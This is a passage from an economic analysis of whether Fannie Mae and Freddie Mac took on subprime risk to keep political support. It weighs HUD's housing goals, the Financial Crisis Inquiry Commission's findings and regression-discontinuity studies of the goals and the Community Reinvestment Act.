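| 2001 | 50% | 86% | HUD's higher goal takes effect |
| 2002 | 50% | 80% | |
| 2003 | 50% | 74% | Accounting scandal at Freddie Mac |
| 2004 | 50% | 48% | Accounting scandal at Fannie Mae; HUD announces goals for 2005 to 2008 |
| 2005 | 52% | 42% | OFHEO demands more capital; the House passes a reform bill and a Senate committee adopts a stricter one |
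| 2006 | 53% | 51% | The Senate bill dies without a vote; Fannie Mae agrees to limit its portfolio |
| 2007 | 55% | 87% | Private subprime lending collapses |
| 2008 | 56% | | The government takes control of both companies |

The penalty for missing a goal was small. HUD could require the company to submit a plan for doing better and could fine it for failing to submit or follow the plan, but could not fine it for missing the goal. Fannie Mae's managers concluded in the 2005 presentation that missing a goal was mainly a risk to the company's reputation.

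That conclusion makes it harder to distinguish obeying the law from seeking political support. A heavy fine would compel a company to meet a quota whatever Congress thought of it, but without one, a quota mostly influences companies that worry about their reputation. Fannie Mae's managers had reason to worry because they regarded the mission as something the company owed in return for its charter. If they bought a risky loan to reach a goal, they were both complying with a regulation and protecting political support. Wallison's view that the goals forced the companies to buy bad loans is therefore closer to the 2008 accusation than it seems, since much of the pressure to meet the goals came from the value of the charter.

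A company that mainly wanted goodwill should have gone well past the goals when Congress was hostile. *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Wallison, 2011), a set of conference slides, compares the goals with the companies' results. Fannie Mae beat its goal by about three points in 2004 and about four in 2006, but by a point or less in 2007, and it missed the goal in 2008. The shrinking margin suggests that the goals had begun to constrain Fannie Mae, and that it was more likely struggling to comply than trying to impress.

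HUD wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the subprime market. Wallison's dissent from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report quotes the department's argument, made in connection with its housing goals, that more borrowers would benefit from stable and standard terms if the companies would "reach deeper into the subprime market". A company that heard this from its mission regulator could reasonably think that subprime loans would earn political goodwill, and could also think that the government had judged them safe.

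The clearest sign that Fannie Mae deliberately sacrificed returns is in its annual report for 2006, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Fannie and Freddie Helped Spawn the Mortgage Crisis* quotes at length. The company told investors that, to meet HUD's goals, it was making some purchases with lower expected returns than usual and had relaxed some lending standards. It warned that the riskier loans "could increase our credit losses". Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and this one gives no amounts. But the company issued it before the worst losses and cited HUD's goals, not profit, as its reason.

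The affordable housing goals cannot explain the two companies' early purchases of subprime securities from Wall Street. NCRC's *Don't Blame the Affordable Housing Goals for the Financial Crisis* (2018) collects the relevant findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. NCRC is a coalition that campaigns for lending in poorer neighbourhoods, but the findings are the commission's. The companies did not need subprime securities to meet their goals in 2003 and 2004. Yet their share of that market peaked in 2004, when they bought about 40 percent of the subprime securities that private firms issued.

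### Losing the market and going back for it

Private lenders made $168 billion of the high-risk loans in the table in 2003, $283 billion in 2004 and $330 billion in 2005. Those amounts and the market shares imply that the two companies' own volume was about $480 billion in 2003, $260 billion in 2004 and $240 billion in 2005. Their high-risk business fell by about half during the scandals, when the political-support hypothesis predicts a rise. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because 2003 was an exceptional year for refinancing. The companies also kept taking on risk by buying Wall Street's securities. But the home loans that politicians could most easily connect with the companies' mission were going to other lenders.

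Thirteen days after the mission presentation, Thomas Lund, who ran Fannie Mae's single-family mortgage business, gave another one. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes the two options he presented. Fannie Mae could keep its lending standards and protect the quality of its mortgages, but lose market share, revenue and customers. Or it could follow the market into riskier loans, although it lacked the systems to manage them and doubted that the price would cover the risk. Lund recommended keeping the standards for the time being, while quietly building the ability to guarantee subprime and Alt-A loans.

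Lund's reasons for and against entering the subprime market were commercial. In June 2005, Congress was considering bills to restrict the company, which gave it a political motive to enter that market and win allies. Lund, the head of the business, advised against it, and the company stayed out for a while.

According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, both companies decided in 2005 and 2006 to buy and guarantee more risky mortgages as the housing market was peaking. Their share of high-risk loans recovered to 51 percent in 2006 and reached 87 percent in 2007, though the 2007 figure was high in large part because private lenders were leaving the market. Risky mortgages rose from 25 percent of the companies' own business in 2003 to 36 percent in 2007, while the low- and moderate-income goal rose by only five percentage points.

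Fannie Mae's managers drew up a confidential strategic plan for 2007 to 2011 after a two-day meeting in June 2007. They proposed to take more credit risk, including in the subprime market, and to raise annual net income from $4.5 billion to $7.3 billion. They expected the company's market value to grow from $65 billion to $120 billion. They complained that the company was "still remarkably risk-averse", having lost only $3.1 billion to bad loans in ten years against $44.2 billion of net income.

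The 2005 presentation treated the mission as a cost that Fannie Mae bore in exchange for its charter. But in the 2007 plan, managers wrote that critics had made the mission "smaller and constraining" and that it should become part of normal business. They argued that lending to people with weaker credit would both serve the mission and earn a good return. They asked the board to state publicly that Fannie Mae was not defining its mission as "high risk/low return".

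Fannie Mae's 2007 plan for its directors contains a profit forecast, with figures, for the same loans that count as a sacrifice under the political-support hypothesis. If the managers believed that forecast, they were not knowingly giving anything up. The plan doesn't mention buying political favour, but that proves little, because a plan for directors is bound to stress growth. According to Courthouse News, Robert Levin, the chief business officer, later testified that Fannie Mae would have been "far less likely" to expand into these products had it anticipated the collapse. He was defending his own record, but the 2007 plan, written without hindsight, supports his account.

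The plan describes the charter as the source of "unique and powerful competitive advantages" and rules out privatisation, as the planners' predecessors had in 1987. The planners also thought the idea of trading the charter's restrictions for a better deal had become a distraction. By mid-2007 they were asking how much business they could do within the charter, which suggests they no longer expected to lose it soon.

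### The commission and its dissenters

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used Fannie Mae as its case study of the two companies. In January 2011 its majority, six members appointed by Democrats, concluded that the companies had contributed to the financial crisis but were not a primary cause. The majority found that the companies loosened their standards to meet investors' expectations of growth, regain market share and secure generous pay for their executives and employees, and that they justified this by pointing to the broad public support for home ownership. It also found that HUD's housing goals had contributed "only marginally" to their purchases of risky mortgages. Almost everyone the commission interviewed on the subject, mostly Fannie Mae's staff and its regulators, agreed that the goals were not the main reason for those purchases.

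Interviews after a disaster are weaker evidence than documents from before it. Regulators who had approved the housing goals had a motive to play down their effect, while executives had a motive to blame the goals, and some did. Levin told the commission that the goals exceeded what the market was naturally producing. Given that motive, it is notable that most employees did not blame the goals. But the commission mainly asked whether housing policy caused the crisis, not whether the companies took risks to keep their privileges. Its finding that they used home ownership as a justification is consistent with a firm seeking profit under political cover, and also with a firm that needed that cover more than usual.

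Wallison, one of the four Republican appointees, dissented alone. The other three wrote a joint dissent that did not adopt his explanation. Wallison argued that the goals had forced Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to compete with banks and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government mortgage insurer, for the same limited group of borrowers. In his account, this competition lowered standards throughout the market and inflated the housing bubble, and when the bubble deflated, far more loans failed than would have in a market without government influence.

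Wallison's argument depends on Pinto's loan counts. Pinto estimated that 27 million mortgages, half of all outstanding U.S. mortgages, were subprime or otherwise high-risk before the crisis. In his slides, Wallison groups these loans by who bore the risk.

| Who bore the risk | Loans | Unpaid amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 12 million | $1.8 trillion |
| FHA and other federal bodies | 5 million | $0.6 trillion |
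| Banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, and HUD programmes | 2.2 million | $0.3 trillion |
| Others, including Wall Street securities | 7.8 million | $1.9 trillion |
| Total | 27 million | $4.6 trillion |

The two companies account for 44 percent of the loans but 39 percent of the money, because their loans were smaller. The dispute is about which loans belong in the table. Few of the 12 million loans came from subprime lenders. Pinto counted any loan to a borrower with a credit score below 660 as subprime, and he placed many loans with small down payments or unusual terms in the Alt-A group, whatever the lender had called them. David Min of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that these loans defaulted much less often than real subprime loans and that grouping them together made the government's part look far larger than it was.

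The commission's own data support the objection. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2 percent of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of the loans in Wall Street's securities. Classifying both groups together hides this more than fourfold difference.

Pinto and Wallison still have a point about disclosure. Pinto gave the commission a 70-page memorandum on his counts in March 2010, and Wallison told the House Financial Services Committee in 2011 that the commission had never properly examined it. Loans with very small down payments are riskier than standard ones even if they are not subprime, and Jaffee's two totals for Fannie Mae, $8 billion and $857 billion, are too far apart to ignore the middle of the range. But neither total settles the political question, because a count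 of loans measures exposure and doesn't show why a manager approved the purchases.

### What the companies told investors

In December 2011 the SEC sued six former executives, three from each company, including the former chief executives Daniel Mudd of Fannie Mae and Richard Syron of Freddie Mac. It alleged that they had misled investors about the amount of subprime lending. Fannie Mae had reported $4.8 billion of subprime loans at the end of 2006, which left out more than $43 billion of loans it had designed for borrowers with weaker credit. Freddie Mac had put its exposure at between $2 billion and $6 billion, while its staff internally classed $141 billion of loans as subprime or similar. All six executives settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

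Commentators drew opposite lessons from the SEC's charges. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Were Into Subprime Lending* took them as proof that the companies' defenders were wrong, including the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2008 that the companies did no subprime lending because they were not allowed to. The Center for American Progress' *Cause and Effect* replied that the charges did not support the claim that housing goals had caused the crisis. Both are right within limits. The SEC's case was about what the companies disclosed, so it does not show why they bought the loans.

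The misstatements alleged in the complaints ran from December 2006 at Fannie Mae, and from March 2007 at Freddie Mac, to August 2008. In 2007, National Mortgage News' *Fannie Provides 10-K Target Dates* reported that Lund had told investors market conditions had turned in Fannie Mae's favour because it had stayed away from subprime. Fannie Mae's managers were privately planning that year to go further into the subprime market.

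This secrecy does not fit easily with the political-support hypothesis, which implies that a firm wants politicians to notice what it is doing. A firm could describe the same loan to Congress as help for a family and to investors as a sound asset, and Fannie Mae had an incentive to do so. But it would then be promoting home ownership to politicians while hiding the danger from everyone, including them, and legislators would not have been asking for risk.

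### How the explanations fit the dates

The political-support hypothesis fits the general setting but mostly doesn't fit the timing of the companies' risk-taking. Threats to the charter were most serious between late 2004 and the end of 2005, and in an August 2005 notice to investors, Fannie Mae listed the reform bills among the matters it had to explain. The companies' direct high-risk business was shrinking during that period. It grew quickly in 2006 and 2007, after the Senate bill had stalled.

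Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that some delay is to be expected, since a company needs time to build systems for risky lending and OFHEO's capital demands left Fannie Mae little room to grow in 2005. They can also reply that the threat never quite passed, because the House approved another reform bill in May 2007. Critics of the companies were also asking for more mission activity. *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and Housing Finance*, which favoured full privatisation, proposed as a second-best policy that the companies concentrate on the buyers they helped most. These replies are reasonable, but a hypothesis that allows an unspecified delay and a permanent threat fits nearly any sequence of purchases.

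The housing goals may have forced some of the later purchases. The goals rose every year from 2005, Fannie Mae's margin narrowed, and the company told investors that it was accepting lower returns to meet the goals. That explanation does not fit the peak in subprime securities in 2004, when the goal had not changed for three years.

The timing best fits the explanation that the companies were pursuing profit and market share. They lost business in 2004 and 2005, debated whether to chase it, and went after it in 2006 and 2007. In August 2007, as private lenders were pulling out, Mudd wrote to OFHEO asking for relief from the limit on Fannie Mae's portfolio. He cited growing turmoil in the housing finance market, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The portfolio earned a large part of the company's profit, so his request fits the profit explanation, in which the companies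 use their public mission to justify expanding profitable business.

Investors had assumed for decades that the government would rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so that assumption does not explain why the companies took more risk when they did. If anything, the scandals made a rescue look slightly less certain just before the risk-taking increased. The assumption does help explain why the companies' creditors did not stop them.

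It is hard to tell when managers sincerely believed in the mission. Those who calculated its cost in 2005 were thinking of it as a transaction, but people who believe in a mission also budget for it.

Keeley's account of franchise value fits Fannie Mae's record better than one might expect. Fannie Mae's most valuable asset was its dominance of the mortgage market, which competition from Wall Street sharply reduced in 2004 and 2005. The company was cautious before then and took more risk afterwards, as the banks Keeley studied did when their charters lost value. But its managers still thought the charter was worth a great deal in 2007, so it had lost only part of its franchise value.

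The records therefore support a limited version of the accusation. Managers at Fannie Mae saw the mission as something they owed in return for the charter, considered subprime loans as a way to fulfill it, and accepted somewhat lower returns to meet goals even though missing them carried little legal penalty. But they appear to have bought most of the dangerous loans for commercial reasons. Economists have also tried to isolate the effect of the goals by comparing loans that barely qualified with loans that barely didn't, a method that doesn't require knowing managers' motives.

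### Under government control

The bargain of 2005 no longer exists. Since September 2008 both companies have been in conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a federal regulator runs a troubled company. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which replaced OFHEO that year, holds the powers of their directors and shareholders, so the government can order the companies to do what it wants.

In June 2025 Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, ordered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to prepare to count borrowers' cryptocurrency as an asset when they assess mortgages. In October 2025 the agency proposed cutting the main goal for home-purchase loans to low-income borrowers from 25 percent to 21 percent for 2026 to 2028. In January 2026 President Trump called for the purchase of $200 billion of mortgage bonds to lower interest rates, and Pulte said the two companies would buy them.

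The proposed goal would require less lending to poorer households, and the bond purchases bring back the interest-rate risk that worried Poole in 2005. The companies' instructions changed as politicians changed their minds about what work was valuable.

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's purchases of $200 billion of bonds at a president's request are evidence of how much risk a government will demand when it has direct control. They cannot show how much risk a company would take voluntarily to win political favour, which is the behaviour that Calomiris and Wallison described. The desire for goodwill can only motivate a firm that is free to refuse and has something to lose by refusing. Managers who refuse an order from the conservator can lose their jobs, and they cannot protect the companies' charters by obeying, because the government already controls both companies.

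## Tests of housing goals and community lending rules

Wallison argued that HUD's housing goals pushed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into dangerous loans. If so, the two companies should have bought more of the mortgages that counted towards a goal than of similar mortgages that narrowly failed to count. Economists can test this without knowing managers' motives, because HUD's rules set sharp cutoffs for which mortgages counted. Those who ran the test after the crash mostly found that the goals changed the companies' purchases by a few percent at most, and found little sign that the goals made mortgages worse.

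This is good evidence against the view that a legal quota drove the losses. It is weaker evidence against the political-support hypothesis, because a company could try to please Congress without treating loans on either side of HUD's cutoffs differently.

### Two neighbourhoods and one line

HUD's goal for underserved areas is the easiest to test. A mortgage on an owner-occupied home counted towards it if the home was in a census tract, a neighbourhood the Census Bureau defines for its statistics, where the median family income was no more than 90 percent of the median for the metropolitan area. So a mortgage usually counted in a tract at 89.5 percent but not in one at 90.5 percent. Two such tracts should otherwise be much alike, with similar houses, incomes and banks. If Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought noticeably more mortgages in the tract at 89.5 percent, the goal is the most likely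 reason.

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It uses an arbitrary cutoff in a rule as a substitute for an experiment, much as if HUD had drawn lots to decide which of two similar neighbourhoods should count.

The method needs more care than this example suggests, because poorer neighbourhoods get fewer mortgages with or without a goal. Bhutta (2009) ran into this problem in *GSE Activity and Mortgage Supply in Lower-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, which used lenders' reports under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, a law that requires most lenders to record each mortgage application and its outcome. Between 1997 and 2002, the two companies bought about 43 mortgages a year in the average tract at 85 to 90 percent of its area's income, and more than 48 in the average tract at 90 to 95 percent. After adjustment for differences in housing and population, purchases were still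 about 3 percent lower in tracts below the 90 percent line. A goal that rewards purchases in poorer tracts should not reduce them, so Bhutta concluded that this comparison was flawed.

His solution was to estimate how purchases change with income on each side of the line, then look for a gap where the two slopes meet. In simplified form, the equation is

log(purchases) = a + τD + b(r − 90) + c(r − 90)D

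Here r is the tract's income as a percentage of the metropolitan median, and D is 1 if r is 90 or less and 0 otherwise. The slope is b above 90 and b + c below it. The gap at 90 is τ, the estimated effect of the goal. A τ of 0.03 means about 3 percent more purchases.

The gap also has to stand out from the ordinary unevenness of mortgage data. *The Subprime Crisis* (Avery and Brevoort 2011), a study of the housing rules, reports that delinquency fell from 11.0 percent in tracts at 61 percent of area income to 10.1 percent in tracts at 67 percent. Neither HUD's goals nor the bank lending rules had a tract cut-off in that range. Yet between 62 and 63 percent, delinquency rose by about a third of a percentage point, so a jump of that size at one of HUD's cut-offs would prove very little.

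### A few percent more purchases

Once Bhutta allowed for the slope, the 3 percent shortfall became a 3 percent gain. His preferred estimates compare tracts within two percentage points of the line and control for how many mortgages the companies had bought there before the goal first rose in 1997. The estimated effect is 3.3 percent, or just over 4 percent after correcting for tracts above the line that still counted toward the goal because many of their residents were minorities.

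The goal also seems to have increased lending itself, by about 3.4 percent. That is about 23 extra mortgages over six years in a tract just below the line, on top of more than 650, and about 25,000 across the roughly 1,100 tracts closest to the line. If the effect was equally strong in every tract down to 70 percent of area income, the total was about 160,000 out of 4.7 million. Bhutta found no sign that these loans displaced subprime or FHA-insured mortgages.

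Even these small numbers may overstate the increase, because the companies could raise their percentage by buying less in places that didn't count. Suppose that without the goal they would have bought 100 mortgages in each of two tracts, with incomes at 89 and 91 percent of the area median. To help meet the goal, they buy 102 in the poorer tract and 98 in the richer one. An economist comparing the tracts would report an increase of about 4 percent, though total purchases have not changed.

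Bhutta also tested for gaps at 30 income levels. He found a positive gap at 81 percent and a negative one at 88 percent, where this goal gave the companies no reason to change their behaviour. He expected one or two gaps to appear by chance in 30 tests but still called these "somewhat disconcerting". They are a reason to treat an effect of 3 or 4 percent as uncertain.

The years 2005 and 2006 matter more for the financial crisis, because loans from those years produced more than half of Fannie Mae's credit losses in the second quarter of 2008. In 2005, HUD raised the goal sharply and updated its list of underserved areas from the 1990 census to the 2000 census, so many tracts that had not counted now did. Bhutta compared 1,850 of these with 5,759 that still did not count, and found that the companies' purchases grew by about ten percentage points more in the newly counted tracts. But incomes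 in those tracts had been falling relative to their areas, so the goal may not have caused the difference. When Bhutta compared only tracts near the cutoff for counting, the difference shrank to about two points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Bhutta did find a clearer effect, of nearly 6 percent, in stable neighbourhoods that had slipped from just above the line to just below it. The law was meant to help neighbourhoods that lenders were neglecting, and these were probably not the neediest ones. They were presumably among the cheapest places to earn credit towards the goal, which fits a company trying to satisfy a rule at the lowest cost. The published version, Bhutta (2012), also finds a small overall effect on purchases and lending.

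Moulton (2014), in *Did affordable housing mandates cause the subprime mortgage crisis?*, tested all three of HUD's goals using individual loan applications. This mattered because two of the goals depended partly or wholly on the borrower's own income, and a study of neighbourhoods cannot test rules based on that. An earlier version, *The 1992 GSE Act and Loan Application Outcomes*, describes the design in detail. Moulton compared applications on either side of each goal's cutoff in 1996 and 1997, soon after HUD set its permanent goals, and again in 2006 and 2007.

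The only effect that stood out was in 2006 and 2007, when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac was about 1.1 percentage points more likely to buy a loan if the borrower's income was just below 60 percent of the area's median. That is an increase of about 4 percent (4.4 percent in the published estimate). Lenders did not make more loans to these borrowers as a result, so the companies apparently bought a slightly larger share of loans that lenders would have made anyway. The goals had no measurable effect on high-price loans, those with an interest rate at least three percentage points above that of a comparable government bond. For 1996 and 1997, Moulton found no significant effect at any of the lines.

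Moulton found that the goal for underserved areas had no real effect, which seems to conflict with Bhutta's findings. Part of the explanation may be that Moulton measured the chance that the companies bought a given loan, which would stay the same if a goal increased lending and purchases by the same percentage. But Moulton also checked the number of loans in each neighbourhood between 2004 and 2008 and found no increase. The difference in dates probably matters more, because Bhutta's clearest evidence comes from 1997 to 2002, which Moulton's loan samples mostly miss. Bhutta's own general estimate for 2005 and 2006 is close to zero, so the two studies largely agree about the years when the companies bought their worst loans.

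### Why the goals had so little effect

Moulton's explanation is that the goals were too easy. When HUD set the goals for 2001 to 2003, it projected what share of the loans the companies could buy would count toward each one. For the main goal, it projected 50 to 55 percent and required 50 percent. For underserved areas, it projected 29 to 32 percent and required 31 percent. For the poorest borrowers, it projected 23 to 26 percent and required 20 percent. A company that bought a representative sample of these loans would have met or nearly met all three goals.

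Moulton suggests that HUD may have kept the goals low because the companies lobbied for low goals, or because it feared that higher ones would cause excessive risk. If the companies did lobby for easy goals, their political influence let them do less mission activity, which is the reverse of what the political-support hypothesis predicts. The same company could have used its influence to avoid mission activity at one time and taken risks to keep political support at another. Levin's complaint that the goals outpaced the market fits the later years better.

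In 2008 Freddie Mac claimed that its losses could have been lower without the goals. Moulton roughly estimated the losses the goals could have caused. He took the top of the range his data allowed, an extra two percentage points, and applied it to every eligible loan made in 2006 and 2007 to borrowers with between 40 and 60 percent of the area's median income. That gives about 21,600 extra purchases, averaging $92,400 each. If a quarter of them had lost their entire value, the loss would have been about $500 million, or less than 0.3 percent of the $187.5 billion the Treasury put into the two companies.

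The calculation favors the companies' critics in some ways, because few failed mortgages lose their entire value. But it covers only loans that the companies bought directly from lenders in the year the loans were made. Older loans made up 17 or 18 percent of purchases in 2005, but the data do not record them as purchases. The data also do not record purchases of the loans most likely to fail, the subprime mortgages inside the securities that the companies bought from Wall Street.

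### Subprime loans inside securities

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use Wall Street's mortgage securities to earn credit toward their housing goals, so these securities matter to any test of the goals. If a security contained 100 mortgages and 60 met the rules for a goal, those 60 would generally count toward it. By 2005 the two companies held more than $350 billion of these securities, which caused their first credit losses in the crisis.

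Ghent, Hernández-Murillo and Owyang (2013), in *Did Affordable Housing Legislation Contribute to the Subprime Securities Boom?*, studied 722,157 subprime and Alt-A mortgages that lenders made in California and Florida between 2004 and 2006 and that Wall Street packaged into securities. All were 30-year loans with adjustable interest rates. About 15 percent fell at least 90 days behind or went into foreclosure within two years.

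Ghent and colleagues tested the housing goals and the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. They compared loans up to two percentage points on either side of each eligibility cutoff. If the rules had encouraged reckless lending, the researchers would have expected lenders to make more loans just inside a cutoff, charge those borrowers less, or accept borrowers who were more likely to default.

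The number of loans did not jump at any of the neighbourhood lines. Interest rates did not differ after adjustment for credit scores, down payments and other loan features. The table shows the estimates for default after the same adjustments. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is hard to tell from zero.

| Rule | A loan counts if | Share of loans that count | Change in chance of default at the line | Standard error |
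|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Reinvestment Act | Tract income is at most 80% of the area median | 40% | −0.5 points | 0.9 |
| Community Reinvestment Act | Borrower's income is at most 80% | 14% | −1.1 points | 1.0 |
| Underserved areas goal | Tract is at least 30% minority, with income at most 120% | 56% | −0.7 points | 0.6 |
| Underserved areas goal | Tract income is at most 90% | 54% | +1.9 points | 1.0 |
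| Goal for the poorest borrowers | Borrower's income is at most 60% | 5% | +1.3 points | 1.4 |
| Goal for the poorest borrowers | Borrower's and tract's incomes are both at most 80% | 9% | −3.3 points | 2.7 |
| Low- and moderate-income goal | Borrower's income is at most 100% | 27% | −2.0 points | 1.0 |

Five of the seven estimates are negative, so loans that counted were, if anything, slightly safer. The main exception is the underserved areas goal at 90 percent, the same line at which Bhutta found extra purchases in earlier years. Loans just below it were almost two percentage points more likely to default. This could be chance, because the estimate is significant only by the loosest conventional standard. Even if none of the seven rules had any effect, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one estimate would meet that standard. But the data also cannot rule out an increase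 of nearly four points at that line. The null results are less precise than the large sample suggests, because only a small part of it lies close to any one line.

The incomes on the loan applications are better evidence that subprime lenders were not trying to meet the goals. The average borrower claimed to earn about $102,000, 73 percent more than the median for the area, but lived in a neighbourhood that was slightly poorer than average. Ghent and colleagues suspect that many borrowers or lenders exaggerated incomes. Overstating income made a loan easier to approve but less likely to count towards the goals for poorer borrowers, so lenders trying to meet those goals would have had a reason to understate it.

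About 70 percent of the loans in the securities met at least one of the rules, including those for banks, and most of these qualified because of where the home was. Subprime lenders did much of their business in poorer and minority neighbourhoods, so a buyer of their loans would have earned a lot of credit towards the underserved areas goal without seeking it. The 70 percent figure therefore does not by itself show that anyone designed the securities to meet the rules.

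Ghent and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 prospectuses, the documents that describe a security to investors. The prospectuses discussed many features of the loans, but none mentioned the housing goals or the Community Reinvestment Act. This is convincing evidence about banks, which earned credit only for securities that the seller had structured specifically for the act. It is less convincing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together bought about a quarter of the safest portions of these securities. Sellers could have privately told such large customers how many loans would count toward the goals.

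Ghent and colleagues still think it plausible that the companies encouraged subprime lending by buying so many of these securities. They claim that the housing goals were not the reason for the purchases.

Avery and Brevoort (2015) also concluded that neither the housing goals nor the Community Reinvestment Act played a significant role in the subprime crisis. They tested whether mortgages performed worse at the lines that defined which neighbourhoods counted under each policy. They also compared places by how many loans lenders sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and by how much of the lending was done by banks subject to the Act. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on what happens at a line, but it could mislead because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may have done more business in places where borrowers were safer.

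### The Community Reinvestment Act

Banks have a similar but looser bargain with the government. They benefit from federal deposit insurance, and since 1977 the Community Reinvestment Act has encouraged them to meet the credit needs of the lower-income communities where they do business. The act sets no quota. Regulators grade each bank's lending and consider the grade when the bank applies to merge with another.

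Ghent and colleagues report that regulators examine large banks every two years and the smallest ones every five. A bank knows in advance which year its next examination will fall in, and the examiners generally consider all of its lending since the previous one. The April 2011 examination of Piedmont Federal Savings Bank, for example, covered every loan from the start of 2008 to the end of 2010. Examiners look for loans to lower-income borrowers as well as loans in lower-income neighbourhoods, so lending only to rich households in poor areas is not enough. Charitable donations and community service by the bank's executives also help.

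A bank therefore has several ways to earn a good grade without risky lending. A good grade is also not hard to get. NCRC's *The Community Reinvestment Act* criticizes the fact that 98 percent of banks pass. The grade should matter most to a bank planning a merger, because officials can delay or refuse the approval it needs, a threat that is more remote for other banks.

Even so, the act seems to have increased lending. In 2008 Bhutta tested it with the same method he used for the housing goals, this time at the act's cutoff of 80 percent of area income. According to Moulton's summary, banks made 4 percent more mortgages in neighbourhoods that qualified under the act between 1994 and 1996, and 8 percent more between 1997 and 2002, after reforms had strengthened the act. In 2007 Christopher Berry and Sarah Lee studied individual applications and found no effect on how often lenders rejected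 them. Both findings can be true if banks attracted more applicants in these neighbourhoods without lowering their standards.

An increase of 8 percent is about twice what Bhutta found for the underserved areas goal, although the act has no numerical target. One possible reason is that a company can stop once it meets a numerical target, while a bank that depends on an examiner's judgement never knows exactly how much is enough. If so, officials with discretion may get more mission activity out of a firm than a quota does, as one would expect if firms respond to the risk of losing official favour.

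The evidence on whether these rules led to dangerous lending, rather than just more lending, is mostly reassuring. In the table above, the two lines on the Community Reinvestment Act show no increase in defaults. Avery and Brevoort found that loans may have performed slightly better in neighbourhoods where banks covered by the act did more of the lending, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *No Evidence That Government Housing Policy Caused the Crisis*. The act also did not apply to most of the lenders responsible for the subprime boom. Ghent and colleagues found that lenders without deposits, which it doesn't cover, made 56 percent of the subprime and Alt-A loans in their sample.

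A test at the 80 percent line would not detect whether a bank took more risk across its whole business to impress its examiners, so the cut-off studies are more reliable about neighbourhoods near the line than about whole banks. Economists can look for bank-wide risk-taking by comparing banks with one another, as Ghent and colleagues note that Agarwal, Benmelech, Bergman and Seru did in 2012. But this approach assigns each loan to the lender that made it, so it misses the credit a bank can earn by buying loans that others made.

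Banks know roughly when their examiners are coming, so another possible test is whether they lend more in the months before an exam. But examiners review years of lending, which gives banks less reason to save their effort for the last few months. The test therefore could not distinguish a bank that lent steadily to please its examiners from one that did not care about them.

### What a cut-off can miss

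A study of a cut-off measures a rule's effect near that point. A company can respond to political pressure in the same way on both sides of the cut-off, and such a study would miss that response.

Suppose Fannie Mae tries to impress Congress by accepting smaller down payments everywhere. As a result, it buys 120 mortgages instead of 100 in a tract at 89 percent of area income, and the same is true in a tract at 91 percent. The new loans are riskier, but regression discontinuity would give an estimate of zero because there is no gap in purchases at the 90 percent line.

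This could happen even if the goals were the reason for the change. A company short of its target might loosen a standard nationally, because that is simpler than writing a separate policy for every tract and some of the extra loans will count toward the target. Wallison's argument is about this kind of general decline in standards. The cut-off studies do not refute his account, but they make it less likely, since a company that badly needed qualifying loans should also have tried harder to find them just inside the lines.

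Moulton raises a related problem, which is that companies seeking loans that met several goals at once may have looked in the poorest neighbourhoods, far from any one goal's cutoff. He tested for an extra effect where two goals overlapped and found none, though some of his estimates were imprecise. Bhutta thinks an effect far from the cutoff is unlikely because expanding there would have cost the companies more. His finding that they favoured stable neighbourhoods supports this view.

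The effect of the goals is harder to test for securities, because a buyer takes the whole security, with loans from both sides of every line. If Fannie Mae bought more securities because they contained many qualifying loans, it would have supplied money for all the loans inside, including those that didn't qualify. Lenders would have had a reason to favour loans just inside the lines only if Fannie Mae's preference reached them through the price. Bhutta acknowledges that the data on direct purchases cannot settle this, but he points out that subprime lending did not jump at the lines, though a jump would be expected if the goals had driven purchases of securities.

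How much the small effects at the cut-offs count against the political-support hypothesis depends on what Congress noticed. If legislators judged Fannie Mae by whether it met HUD's goals, a loan at 91 percent earned no credit with HUD or with them, so political pressure should have had a visible effect at the cut-offs. Bhutta lists bad publicity and the eventual loss of congressional support among the possible penalties for missing a goal. In that case, the small effects count against the political explanation almost as much as against the legal one. But if legislators cared about headline promises, such as Johnson's trillion-dollar pledge, or about home ownership in general, a loan at 91 percent was as useful as one at 89.

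Bhutta also sees a political benefit in goals that companies can meet without effort. Meeting the regulator's publicised target makes a company look useful, which helps justify its privileges. Easy goals can also serve as an "excuse" for risks the company wanted to take anyway. In neither case would the goals change which loans the company bought near the line, so this account predicts an estimate of zero.

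Political protection may also reduce mission activity. If a lender's home-state senator takes over the committee that oversees it, the lender may feel safe enough to make fewer loans to poorer borrowers, since extra loans would gain it little additional support. Comparing the same lender before and after such a change would test this much better than comparing its business on either side of a cut-off, because a powerful senator protects the business on both sides.

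## Banks under rescue or government pressure

Economists could not use HUD's cut-offs to tell whether a company changed its whole business to please officials. For that, they need a case where a government gained power over some firms and not others, or needed a favour much more in one month than in the next. Two such cases involve banks. In late 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in hundreds of American banks, and the government then encouraged those banks to lend during a recession. From 2010 several euro-area governments had trouble borrowing, and banks in those countries bought large amounts of their own governments' bonds.

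Both kinds of business were risky. Borrowers default more often in a recession, and a bank that holds a lot of its own government's debt will be in trouble just when the government is. But the banks had a reason to take risks besides pleasing officials, because they had just watched governments rescue banks and could expect more rescues. It is therefore hard to tell whether a bank takes risks because it expects a rescue or because it wants to please the officials who could provide one.

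### Approved and rejected banks

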